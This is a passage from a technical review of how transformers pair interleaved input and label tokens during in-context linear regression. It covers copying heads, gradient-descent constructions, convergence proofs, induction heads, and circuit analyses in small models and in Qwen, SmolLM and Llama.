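With softmax in the copying layer, scaling the scores up can't be offset by scaling the values down, because larger scores make the attention sharper. But softmax still leaves the size of the scores loosely determined. With 21 tokens in view, doubling the key-query weights raises a score advantage of 10 to 20 but hardly changes the copy.

Examining the heads individually can also be misleading. When von Oswald and colleagues trained one softmax layer with two heads on merged tokens, the off-diagonal entries of the two heads' key-query matrices were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. The diagonal pattern of the construction appeared clearly only after they scaled each matrix by the strength of its head's output and added the two.

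A blurred copy can make the regression step look wrong. In the running example, suppose the second label token receives a mix of 80 percent its own input and 20 percent the first input, so that it holds $(0.2, 0.8)$ instead of $(0,1)$. A second layer with the constructed weights then predicts 2.6 for the query $(1,-1)$ instead of 3. The layer computes the gradient step correctly, but on a slightly different dataset. An analyst who assumed clean pairs would look for the fault in the regression. If the copying continues over several layers, the dataset also changes during the regression.

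The number of layers also does not reveal the number of optimisation steps. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms*, transformers with three and seven layers had almost the same errors, at every context length, as three and seven steps, respectively, of the paper's own optimisation method. The first layer also does the pairing, so either it does other useful work at the same time or some later layers do more than one step's worth. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers tuned the method for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers, but it does not show that each layer performs one step.

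### A comparison across both formats

Anwar and colleagues tried to compare models' algorithms without examining their internals. They altered a few examples in the context to make one model give a wrong answer they had chosen, then gave the altered context to another model. If the two models used the same algorithm, the second should give the same wrong answer.

Anwar and colleagues proved that changing a single example can make the one-layer linear model on merged tokens give any chosen answer, at any stage of training. The model takes one gradient step, which cannot detect outliers. GPT-2-style models on interleaved tokens were vulnerable too, but contexts designed for the linear model increased their errors without bringing their answers close to the chosen one. The researchers conclude that the larger models do not take a single gradient step.

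That conclusion is well supported, but we could expect it from their much better accuracy, and it would hold even if both models received merged tokens. Take the examples $x_1 = (1,0)$ with label 2 and $x_2 = (1,1)$ with label 1, and the query $(1,1)$. One gradient step with $\eta/N = 1$ predicts 4. Changing the second label from 1 to 4 moves this prediction to 10, while the least-squares prediction moves from 1 to 4. The two methods respond differently even though neither involves copying, so contexts designed to cause errors in one need not cause the same errors in the other.

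The comparison also changes many things at once:

| | Linear model | GPT-2-style models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Merged | Interleaved |
| Depth | 1 layer | 2 to 16 layers |
| Attention | Linear | Softmax, 8 heads, causal mask |
| MLPs | None | One per layer |
| Loss | At the query | At every input |
| Training | 2 million steps, 1,024 sequences each | 500,000 steps, 64 sequences each |

The larger models also began training on five-dimensional inputs and worked up to 20 dimensions, so we can't tell from the results how much of the difference comes from the token format. Training the GPT-2-style architecture on both separate and merged tokens, with the loss only at the query each time, would separate the effect of the format from most of the other differences.

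Anwar and colleagues also compared the GPT-2-style models with least squares. The predictions of the two methods differed more as the chosen wrong answers became less like ordinary ones. When the researchers altered inputs, the predictions differed more for contexts designed against the transformers than for those designed against least squares. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks. Copying could introduce such a weakness, because least squares receives its inputs and labels already paired.

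Comparing models that differ only in random seed avoids mixing causes. Altered contexts transferred well between models with three or six layers, but progressively worse between larger ones, even though the larger models performed similarly on ordinary data. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn different algorithms from different seeds. They call the lack of a mechanistic analysis an important limitation, and do not determine whether the models use different algorithms or different parameterisations of the same one.

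A change of basis alone can't explain this. The two models in the example above have different second-layer weights but agree on every context, including altered ones, so any context that misled one would mislead the other. The larger models must compute different functions, at least on unusual data, but the difference could come from the copying step.

Suppose a copying head gives the correct neighbour a score of 10 for its position, but also adds half of each token's first input coordinate to that token's score. This hardly matters on ordinary inputs, but if someone changes a distant token's first coordinate to 20, that token also scores about 10 and takes roughly half of the attention. A model trained from another seed might lack this flaw, or have it in a different coordinate, while its later layers do the same regression. Nobody seems to have tested this.

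### From pairing to an algorithm

Researchers need to know what the later layers receive before they can soundly analyze what those layers do with it, so they first have to locate the pairing. Von Oswald and colleagues did this with the first layer's sensitivity to neighbouring tokens, Guo and colleagues with probes at the label tokens, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms* with probes and attention scores. Akyürek and colleagues probed for the products of inputs and labels, which locates pairing only indirectly.

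Probes can't show whether the prediction depends on a copy, which also limits what we can conclude from *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026). The paper gave TabPFN a task whose answer was $a \cdot b + c$. By layer 5, probes recovered the inputs from the answer token very accurately, which the paper interprets as copying.

The next task is therefore to intervene on the pairing and measure how the predictions change. A method that Darade and Thorat used on their arithmetic models would suit copying that is spread over several layers. They blocked attention from the output tokens to one earlier token, first in the lowest layer, then in the lowest two, and so on, then repeated the process from the top layer down. In a regression model, one could block each label token's attention to its own input in the same way, leaving all other attention in place. The layers at which the error rises would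 show where the predictions depend on that attention.

The measured effect of removing a head can depend on how it is removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) removed heads from GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, during a copying task. It compared a naive implementation with a corrected one that removes a head before the output projection mixes the heads together. The two sets of measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. The paper also recommends comparisons with matched control heads, on data that played no part in choosing the head, and a continuous measure with room to change. For regression, squared error at late positions would be such a measure. At the first input there are no examples to pair, so removing a copying head should make little difference.

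Different interventions can also point to different layers, because a layer can be necessary for a prediction without being the best place to restore that prediction. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, removing one of the three heads had its largest effect in the first layer, but restoring its clean values in a corrupted run had the largest effect six layers later.

A common method, removing heads while holding all attention patterns fixed, would not detect a forward copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) recommends this method because it makes each head's contribution linear and easy to measure in a model without MLPs. But in the regression construction, the copied inputs affect the prediction only through the second layer's attention scores. The model cannot do the regression without the copies, yet removing them changes the prediction only if those scores are allowed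 to change.

Once an intervention confirms the pairing, one can fit an algorithm to the remaining layers. The algorithm should receive the pairs as the model stores them, including any blur. Regressing the label tokens' activations on the inputs estimates the matrix $R$, which one can use to convert the next layer's key-query weights back into the original coordinates. In the quarter-turn example, this recovers the identity matrix and makes the two models comparable again.

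The later layers of softmax models may be simple enough for such an analysis. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms* replaced these layers with linear ones. One could compare the weights of those linear layers with a gradient step, but the study did this only for models with merged tokens.

Existing fits are less direct. Von Oswald and colleagues matched the loss of their two-layer interleaved model to that of one gradient descent step. Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of whole models with those of several regression methods and found that the best match changed with model size and noise. Guo and colleagues came closer to isolating the later layers by feeding new inputs into them. No published study seems to have located the pairing in an interleaved regression model, tested it separately, and then fitted an algorithm to the layers above it.

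Such a fit should also predict the model's mistakes. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this for their one-layer merged model by applying the layer repeatedly. With each update reduced to 75 percent of its size, the model's loss fell at the same rate as gradient descent's over 50 repetitions. Anwar and colleagues' altered contexts would be a harder test for an interleaved model. If the fitted algorithm mispredicts the model's outputs on them, replacing the model's copies with exact ones, written in the same basis, would show whether the copying or the regression is responsible.

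## What the copying step does to proofs

Theorists have proved what the best model with one layer of linear attention computes and that training can find it, but their proofs require merged tokens, each holding an input and its label. If a first layer has to pair inputs with labels, the loss becomes a much more complicated function of the weights, and most theory avoids this by assuming they are already paired. Theorists have also proved that gradient descent can learn which token to copy, but for sequences of symbols rather than regression.

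### The best single layer

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that a single linear attention layer with the lowest possible loss performs one step of gradient descent. The inputs and regression weight vectors are standard normal, and the labels may contain noise. The theorem covers every choice of weights for the layer, including weights that do not resemble von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

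For a given context, the layer's prediction is a linear function of the query, $v \cdot x_q$. Mahankali and colleagues first show that the expected loss is a constant plus $\mathbb{E}\|v - \hat w\|^2$, where $\hat w$ is the ridge regression solution. The expected loss is therefore lowest when $v$ is as close as possible to $\hat w$.

The rest follows from symmetry. With merged tokens, $v$ can depend on the context only through $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, $\sum_i y_i^2$ and $b = \sum_i y_i x_i$. If all the labels change sign, $\hat w$ and $b$ change sign too, but the other two sums do not. Including those two sums in $v$ can therefore only raise the loss, which leaves $v = Ab$ for some matrix $A$. No direction in the input space is special, so the best $A$ is a multiple of the identity, and only one number remains to be found:

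$$v = \eta\, b, \qquad \eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat w \cdot b]}{\mathbb{E}[b \cdot b]} .$$

For noiseless labels this gives $\eta = 1/(N+d+1)$, or $1/21$ for ten examples in ten dimensions.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves a similar result for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The best layer for these inputs takes a preconditioned gradient step. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the paper finds a similar minimum with ReLU attention.

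### Training that reaches the optimum

Zhang and colleagues show that gradient flow from a particular kind of starting point does not get stuck away from the global minimum. At the start, the values depend only on the label, scaled by $u$, and the scores depend only on the inputs, through a matrix $U$. All other relevant weights are zero, and the symmetry between $w$ and $-w$ keeps them at zero. The prediction is then $\frac{u}{N}\, b^\top U x_q$.

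In one dimension $U$ is a number, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\Big[\big(1+\tfrac2N\big)(uU)^2 - 2uU + 1\Big].$$

This is a parabola in the product $uU$, with its minimum at $N/(N+2)$. If $u$ and $U$ start equal and positive, they stay equal, and their product moves steadily to the minimum. If they start with equal sizes and opposite signs, both shrink towards zero and the model never learns the task.

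The general proof works in much the same way. At initialization, $u^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $U$, and gradient flow preserves this equality. The theorem also requires a small initial scale $\sigma$, which must be below about 0.55 for ten examples in ten dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula for the trained model that holds for test contexts of any length. Trained on contexts of 30 examples in five dimensions, the model multiplies the average of $y_i x_i$ by $1/1.2$. Its predictions on very long test contexts are therefore a sixth too small, and their squared error is 2.8 percent of the error from always predicting zero.

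### Where a copying layer breaks the argument

Mahankali and colleagues explain in a footnote that separate tokens would add attention scores between pairs of labels and between labels and the inputs of other examples, and that merging the tokens simplifies the analysis. A greater difficulty is that, with separate tokens, $b$ does not appear in the one-layer formula, so the best linear layer predicts zero. A useful theorem therefore requires at least two layers.

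Suppose the first layer attends only by position, and let $\alpha_{k\ell}$ be the weight with which it adds the content of token $\ell$ to token $k$. Among the sums that the second layer can use, the matched product $y_i x_i$ has the coefficient

$$\alpha_{2i,\,2i-1}\,(1+\alpha_{2i,\,2i}) + (1+\alpha_{2i-1,\,2i-1})\,\alpha_{2i-1,\,2i} + \sum_{k \neq 2i-1,\,2i} \alpha_{k,\,2i}\,\alpha_{k,\,2i-1} .$$

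The first term describes pairing at the label token, the second at the input token, and the sum at any other token. The coefficient already contains products of first-layer weights before the second layer's weights multiply it.

As a result, the loss is no longer convex. A later token can collect $x_i$ and $y_i$ with weights of 1 and 1, or of $-1$ and $-1$. Both choices give a coefficient of 1, but the midpoint between them gives a coefficient of 0. Softmax rules out negative weights but leaves a similar problem. Two models may each pair the tokens with weights of one half, at different later tokens, and get a coefficient of $\frac14$. Averaging their attention weights reduces the coefficient to $\frac18$.

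If the first layer's scores also depend on content, the algebra quickly gets more complicated. One linear layer multiplies three token vectors, one each for the value, key and query, so the expected squared error involves products of six. Two linear layers multiply up to nine token vectors, so the squared error involves products of up to eighteen.

Softmax makes proofs harder in two more ways. First, when the scores depend on random inputs or labels, the attention weights are ratios of sums of exponentials, whose averages rarely have a closed form. Xing and colleagues handle this in their one-layer theorem by letting the number of examples go to infinity. Second, softmax copies exactly only when the scores are infinite. If an exact copy is best, no finite parameters reach the minimum, and one can only prove that training approaches it.

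Position codes also add unknowns. With merged tokens, the order of the examples does not matter, and the same $\eta$ applies to all of them. A masked first layer has 231 position weights for ten interleaved examples and a query. If the model learns each weight separately, training does not determine the weights for positions beyond the training length, so a result that covers test contexts of any length needs a further assumption.

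The best two-layer model may also do more than copy and then take one gradient step, because a second head in the copying layer can transform the query at the same time. A proof would have to account for anything useful the copying layer can do besides copying.

Depth alone does not rule out such proofs. According to Mahankali and colleagues, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent* also shows that the best two-layer linear model performs two steps of preconditioned gradient descent, under restrictions on the weights and with inputs that vary equally in every direction. For more layers, the paper shows only that such steps correspond to a critical point, where the gradient vanishes or becomes arbitrarily small. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* proves that gradient flow converges for a linear layer applied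 repeatedly. In both cases every layer or pass does the same kind of work, whereas a copying layer does something different from the layers above it.

Two layers can be hard to analyse even then. *Context Collapse* works out the best weights for two-dimensional regression when a linear layer is applied twice. These weights only rescale the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more.

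### A different regression problem at every input

The theorems for merged tokens measure the loss only at the query. Models with interleaved tokens usually predict at every input, and with a causal mask each input has a different set of earlier pairs.

This matters even for a model that takes one step. By the formula for $\eta$, the best multiplier for $\sum_j y_j x_j$ in five dimensions is $1/7$ after one example and $1/36$ after 30, so a single shared multiplier can't be best for both.

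The problem is worse with several steps. A stack of merged layers can keep a single remaining error in each example's label slot because all tokens fit the same weights. Under a causal mask, the weights for a late input depend on more examples than the weights for an early one, so the same example has a different error for each later input. With 41 pairs, there are $41 \cdot 40/2 = 820$ such errors but only 41 label slots to hold them.

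For instance, let $x_1 = (1,0)$ with label 2 and $x_2 = (1,1)$ with label 1, so that $w = (2,-1)$, and multiply each update by one half. After one step, the query token's weights are $(1.5, 0.5)$, which leave an error of 0.5 on the first example. But the first example's token cannot attend to the second example, so its slot holds 1, the error after one step on the first example alone. In the second step, gradient descent would move the weights to $(1.25, 0)$, while the masked stack moves them to $(1.5, 0)$. With further layers, the stack converges to $(1.5, -0.5)$, which fits the second example but not the first.

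In Proposition B.4, Guo and colleagues avoid this by having each input token store its own weight estimate, $w_i$, which every layer uses to recompute the errors. The query token in the example then computes the correct errors, 0.5 and $-1$, and reaches $(1.25, 0)$. All the input tokens update their estimates in parallel, each using the pairs before it. Storing the estimates takes $d$ extra numbers per input token.

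In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the attention score compares two inputs and the value is the label. Here the score contains the error and the value is the input $x_j$, because the gradient is a sum of inputs weighted by errors. The key must therefore contain $y_j$ and the value must contain $x_j$. Both come from the same token, so this method still needs a copying layer first.

Guo and colleagues exclude the current input, which has no visible label, by taking the difference between two ReLU heads with the offset $R(3i-3j-1)$, where $R$ is at least as large as any label or prediction. For earlier examples, the offset is at least $2R$ and the rest of the score is at most $1.5R$ in size, so the difference keeps them. For the current input, the offset is $-R$ and the rest is at most $0.5R$ in size, so the difference drops it.

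The proof shows that, with enough of these layers, some choice of weights brings the prediction at every input as close to that of ridge regression as desired. It does not cover training the weights by gradient descent.

### Starting from finished pairs

Many theorists make the pairing an assumption. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, study sequences in which each state is a matrix times the one before, $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, with a new $W$ for every sequence. In the first part of their analysis, they replace each state with an augmented token,

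$$e_t = (0,\; s_t,\; s_{t-1}),$$

which holds a label, $s_t$, its input, $s_{t-1}$, and a blank for the prediction. They prove that the best linear attention layer then takes one gradient step towards $W$, provided that the possible matrices commute and that each block of the layer's weights is a multiple of the identity.

Their loss covers every position, so the best step size is a compromise between context lengths:

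$$\frac{\sum_{T=2}^{T_{\max}} T}{\sum_{T=2}^{T_{\max}} \big(T^2 + (d-1)\,T\big)} .$$

For a single length $T$, this ratio would be $1/(T+d-1)$. With $d = 5$, that would be 0.167 for length 2 alone and 0.042 for length 20 alone. The compromise across lengths up to 20 is 0.056.

Sander and colleagues justify the augmented tokens by proving that a two-head softmax attention layer can produce them to any accuracy. They still call it a strong assumption that earlier layers produce these tokens. They object to merged tokens in regression for the same reason, since nothing guarantees that a transformer's first layer would join the input and label tokens. In the second part of their paper, they drop the augmented tokens and characterise the best one-layer model with position codes, again for commuting matrices.

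The defence that copying is easy to express has some merit, because one attention head can do it and the copy need not be exact. Suppose each label token receives 80 percent of its own input and 20 percent of the previous one. With 30 examples in five dimensions, the best gradient step then has about 17.4 percent of the squared error of always predicting zero, compared with 16.7 percent for exact pairs. A theorem about exact pairs is therefore a reasonable guide to a model whose copying is slightly inexact.

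If the first layer already copies each input and its label into the same token, and the leftover tokens do not interfere, the theorems for merged tokens describe what the next layer should do. They don't show that training produces this copying step, or that a first layer trained together with the second does nothing else.

An existence proof supports only limited conclusions about training. Guo and colleagues note that the size of their network limits how many training sequences are needed to find a transformer that performs almost as well. This guarantee assumes that weights with a low training loss can be found, but gradient descent may not find them. It also covers only the error, and a model could reach the same error without copying the way the construction does.

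Recent theory still uses merged tokens. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, puts a constant, the input and its label in each token. His two-layer model, with linear attention and layer normalisation, computes the least-squares line directly, using the normalisation to divide by the variance of the inputs. In his experiment, a trained model mainly uses this method, but he does not prove that training leads to it.

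Some problems with token roles remain after merging. In Hagiwara's construction, the query's input and blank label enter the same averages as the examples, so he needs many examples to make the query's effect negligible. He points out that masks or position codes can help attention treat tokens differently, and that one can also design the prompt to avoid the problem.

### A proof that training finds the right token

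In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) show how the pairing arises from training. Their sequences consist of symbols from a small alphabet. Each symbol is either drawn independently or depends on one earlier symbol, its parent. Each position's parent, if it has one, stays the same throughout training, but each sequence has new probabilities for what follows each parent symbol. Alternating inputs and labels are a special case, in which each label's parent is the input just before it.

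In their model, the first layer has one trainable score for each pair of positions, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights. The layer writes what it copies into separate coordinates. The second layer compares the copied symbols with the query's symbol and averages the labels of those that match.

The first layer trains first, with its scores starting at zero, while the second layer stays fixed with a small strength $\beta_0$. Then the second layer trains. For long enough sequences, Nichani and colleagues prove that each token with a parent ends up with all but about $1/T$ of its attention on that parent, where $T$ is the sequence length. The loss also approaches its minimum as $T$ grows.

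The proof works because the gradient measures statistical dependence. Up to a small error, the benefit to token $i$ of attending to its parent is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s'|s)^2}{\mu(s')}\Big] - 1 ,$$

where $\pi(s'|s)$ is the probability of symbol $s'$ given the parent symbol $s$, and $\mu$ gives the overall frequency of each symbol. This is a form of mutual information between the two tokens. A token's parent always has more of it than any other earlier token, so its score grows fastest.

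Suppose there are two symbols. In half the sequences, the label equals its input with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. Across all sequences, the label is independent of the input, just as $w$ and $-w$ cancel in regression. But the expression above is $(2 \cdot 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ for the first kind and $(2 \cdot 0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ for the second. The expression squares the dependence within each sequence before averaging, so the dependence does not cancel. The benefit is zero for every other token the label could attend to, including itself.

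The theorem also shows that the first layer's gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$, which therefore sets the pace of learning. So the first layer can learn only because the second already compares symbols in the right way, if weakly. This dependence between layers could explain the slow start of von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer model. Training in stages means a proof does not have to track both layers at once.

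Several other simplifications separate the result from regression. The model can attend only by position in the first layer, and that layer's output has its own coordinates, so training determines which token is copied but not whether copying happens or where the copy is written. The training loss is an average over unlimited data. Every symbol must have a positive probability after every parent. This excludes labels that are exact functions of their inputs, although Nichani and colleagues give that kind of task as an example of their setting.

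Their experiments relax some of these restrictions. They trained all the attention and output weights of a two-layer model on sequences of 20 tokens that alternated inputs and labels, using 10 symbols. The model still kept each layer's output in separate coordinates. The only large weights were in the three blocks that the theory keeps, and the first-layer block matched the pattern of parents. When a token had several parents, different heads learned to attend to different ones, but the proof does not cover that case.

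The first step of the argument has a counterpart in linear regression. Let the first layer give label token $i$ the mixture $c_i = \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$ in separate coordinates, with weights that depend only on position, and let the second layer predict $\beta \sum_i y_i\,(c_i \cdot x_q)$. For standard normal inputs and small $\beta$, the benefit of raising $a_{ij}$ is proportional to

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[y_q\, y_i\, (x_j \cdot x_q)\big] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot x_i)(w \cdot x_j)\big],$$

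which is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}\|w\|^2$ when $j = i$ and zero otherwise. At first, then, the label token gains only from attending to its own input. This calculation again fixes the form of the second layer and ignores what happens once $\beta$ is no longer small.

Dong and colleagues identify critical points for linear transformers with interleaved input and label tokens. Their analysis covers regression itself, including the pairing step, but training does not necessarily end at any particular one of these points. A full convergence proof would have to follow both layers from a generic start, while the copy is still imprecise and the second layer is learning to use it.

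## Similar pairing steps in sequence models and language models

In a prompt that lists film reviews, each followed by a verdict, the review and the verdict are also separate tokens, and a language model that learns from the list has to connect them. Several studies have found attention heads that copy earlier content into a later token, much as the copying layer does in regression. The later layers are less similar. In language models, they seem mainly to look up a stored answer. The best evidence for layers that fit a rule to the pairs comes from small transformers trained on simulated sequences.

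### Previous-token heads and induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another A, the circuit predicts B. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies each token's content into the token after it, so the token for B also carries A. In the second layer, an induction head at the later A attends to the token that carries a copy of A, which is B, and makes B more likely as the next token. Attention-only models develop this circuit with two layers but not with one.

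The previous-token head does the same thing as a head that copies each regression input forward into its label token. Both heads copy the preceding token's content into the current token. A later layer then uses the copied content as the key and the token's own content as the value.

The second layer is where they differ. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* writes the induction head's prediction as an average weighted by similarity. In the notation of regression it is

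$$\hat y_q = \sum_i y_i\, \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x_q}},$$

where a large $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on the most similar input. In the running example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and labels $2$ and $-1$, the query $(1,-1)$ is most similar to the first input, so the head returns 2. The right answer is 3, which one gradient step finds. No value of $\beta$ would help, because a weighted average cannot be larger than the largest label. This is no handicap in text, where the answer is usually one of the tokens already seen.

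### The sharp copy can come last

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses how a two-layer softmax model learns to look up labels when items and labels are separate tokens. The researchers prove that if training starts from zero weights and the data have no preferred direction, gradient descent changes only 19 combinations of weights, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three grew large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the query attend to the label whose copied item matches its own, and the third sends that label to the output. When they trained only these three, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner.

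In this reduced model, the output weight provably reaches one half first, then the matching weight, then the copying weight. With $N$ pairs in the context, the output weight takes time proportional to $N$ to reach one half, and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$. The proof assumes perpendicular inputs of length one and a query that always matches the last pair.

This order arises because untrained softmax attention already averages the tokens in view. The average contains the correct label, so passing it to the output lowers the loss a little. Under a causal mask, each label token also holds a faint copy of its own item, which the second layer can learn to match. A sharper copy helps only once the matching works. Even when the copying weight reaches one half, the copy is still blurred, because at the last label of ten pairs the preceding item gets about 8 percent of the attention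 and each of the other tokens about 5 percent.

In von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer regression model, by contrast, the first layer became sensitive to neighbouring tokens before the loss fell. That model had no causal mask, so its initial averages did not link any label to its own input. Regression also lacks the easy first stage, because labels alone do not help. Whether copying comes first therefore depends on the task and the mask.

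The same study also trained an ordinary attention-only transformer and read the circuit from its weights. The researchers expressed the second layer's weights in terms of the vectors the first layer writes, which removes the arbitrary choice of basis that makes interleaved regression models hard to compare. In these coordinates, a single diagonal or a line just below it dominated each layer.

### Soft matching

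An induction head can work without an exact match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) studies sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the last $k$ tokens, with new probabilities for every sequence. In the paper's construction, the first layer has $k$ heads. The first copies the token one place back, the second copies the one two places back, and so on, so each token then carries the $k$ tokens before it.

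The second layer compares these with the last $k$ tokens of the whole sequence. A position where $r$ of them agree gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, and each token's probability is the sum of the weights at the positions where it appears. Suppose $k = 2$, and the context has one full match followed by A, two half matches each followed by B, and four mismatches each followed by C. With $\beta = 1$, A gets a probability of 0.44, B gets 0.32 and C gets 0.24. With $\beta = 5$, A gets 0.99, close to the result of counting only exact matches.

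Partial matches help when exact ones are rare. Attention to a marker at the beginning of the sequence can also help by adding a fixed amount to every token's count.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences with $k = 2$ and five symbols. The first-layer heads focused their attention on the tokens one and two places back and copied them, while the second layer spread its attention over full and partial matches. A standard transformer with MLPs and layer normalisation showed the same attention patterns. When contexts ending in the same token had similar continuations, a version of the construction with only two trainable parameters predicted as well as the fully trained models. This agreement supports the proposed circuit more strongly than the attention maps alone would.

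Soft matching also narrows the gap between lookup and regression. For small $\beta$, the weighted average in the formula above is approximately

$$\hat y_q \approx \bar y + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)\,(x_i \cdot x_q),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. The second term is a gradient step on labels with their average removed. One softmax head can therefore act as a lookup when its scores are large and as something close to a gradient step when they are small. Both use the same pairs and similar weights, so finding the copying head does not settle which of the two the next layer performs.

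### Copying followed by fitting in sequence models

The models in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms* predict the next state of a simulated system. In the simplest case, the system is linear and has new coefficients for every sequence. The researchers call the learned procedure mesa-optimization, meaning that training produced a network that itself runs an optimisation method on its context. The probes and attention maps described earlier showed that the models' first layers join each state to the one before it, and Guo and colleagues found similar copying in their dynamical-system models. In nonlinear systems, the early layers first compute useful features of each state and then join neighbouring tokens.

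This joining step is exactly the first layer of an induction circuit. To find out what follows it, the researchers compared lookup with least squares on systems of increasing dimension, keeping the number of examples per dimension fixed. Lookup got worse even with the best $\beta$, because few past states are close to the current one in high dimensions. The performance of least squares barely changed. A sharp lookup is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that, in high dimensions, linear attention can replace any one of the later softmax layers with little loss in performance.

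Probes gave more specific evidence. Least squares can reach its answer in one gradient step if earlier layers have already transformed the current state $s_t$ into

$$\Big(S S^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} s_t ,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the past states and $1/\lambda$ is a small penalty. Linear probes recovered this quantity better in deeper layers and longer contexts. They also recovered the next state better, but that would happen in any model whose predictions improve with depth. The transformed state is more telling, since a lookup has no use for it.

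The researchers also built a two-layer model, with a softmax layer that does the copying and a layer that solves least squares exactly. It predicted better than any other model in the study, including much deeper ones, which shows that copying followed by least squares suits these tasks very well. Together with the probes and the linear replacements, this result is good evidence that the later layers make gradient-like updates, although the probes don't establish causation. The evidence covers only models trained on sequences whose rule is linear, or linear after a fixed transformation.

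### Removing a previous-token head in Qwen2.5

Pretrained language models also have previous-token heads, but these can carry information about more than the previous token. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave such models sequences in which a few random tokens recurred in several fixed orders. For example, "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" might follow one another at random. The token c is followed by a in the second order and by b in the third, so to predict the next token, the model must find an earlier c that appeared in the same order as the current one.

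In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 4 in layer 13 always attended to the previous token. Probes on its output predicted, with over 90 percent accuracy, whether the current group of tokens had the same order as the group before. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right order.

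Other heads must supply the previous token's identity, because otherwise the induction head should have lost its successors as well when this head was removed. This head seems to add wider context, since by layer 13 the previous token's vector already contains information from the tokens before it. Similarly, in a deep regression model that copies halfway up the network, the label tokens might receive the input mixed with earlier examples.

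Saanum and colleagues also removed all the heads whose outputs revealed the order with more than 85 percent accuracy. Predictions became much worse, while removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. This suggests that the heads carrying order information matter as a group. Without the induction heads, the model predicted at chance level.

### Label tokens that store the class of a sentence

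The closest match to interleaved regression in a language model comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). Its prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The last sentence's label is missing, and the model has to supply it. Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three to four billion parameters, before any instruction tuning.

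On their account, each label token comes to hold both its own identity and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers (10 to 23) attend from the label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the label token. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching labels. The stored class is the key and the label is the value, as in a regression model after the forward copy. The model processes the input before copying it, as in Guo and colleagues' construction.

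To test this, Gao and Gao made pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect and moved keys or values from one run into the other. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other under the model. The table shows changes in the margin for Qwen3-4B. The last two columns show the effect of moving only the values, or only the keys, that the eight most selective readers take from the label tokens.

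| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Values only | Keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |
| Replace one sentence with another of the same class | +0.08 | within ±0.06 | within ±0.06 |

As the account predicts, changing the labels acts through the values, and changing a sentence's class acts through the keys. The last row shows that the effect depends on the sentence's class rather than the particular sentence. Eight reader heads account for only part of each effect. Replacing what all heads in layers 21 to 29 read at the label tokens reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 effect in the second row. In Llama, changing a sentence's class had a much smaller effect, 0.23, which acted through the label tokens in the middle layers.

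This replacement test shows that later layers use the information the label token stores about its sentence. Interleaved regression models have not yet been tested in this way.

The evidence about individual writers is weaker. No writer accounts for more than 5 percent of the effect, and removing six of them did no more than removing six random heads from the same layers. The top twenty together account for between 64 and 92 percent. The effect is also spread across many readers. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02, but the most important single reader accounted for only 0.09. Searching for one copying head might succeed in a two-layer regression model but would probably fail here.

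Gao and Gao also added the class to the network by hand. The models never learned to label made-up words by features such as whether the number of letters is even, because they do not represent such features. Adding a class direction at both the label tokens and the query raised accuracy on these prompts from 50 to 71 percent, while adding it in only one place barely changed accuracy. The readers can therefore use a pairing that the model did not produce, provided that the query carries a matching signal.

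Another test kept only 79 heads active at the final position and replaced the output of all other heads there with typical values. This preserved about 60 percent of the margin, far more than a random set of 79 heads did. The complete network still processed the label tokens, so the test covers only how the final position reads information from them and not how the network writes it there.

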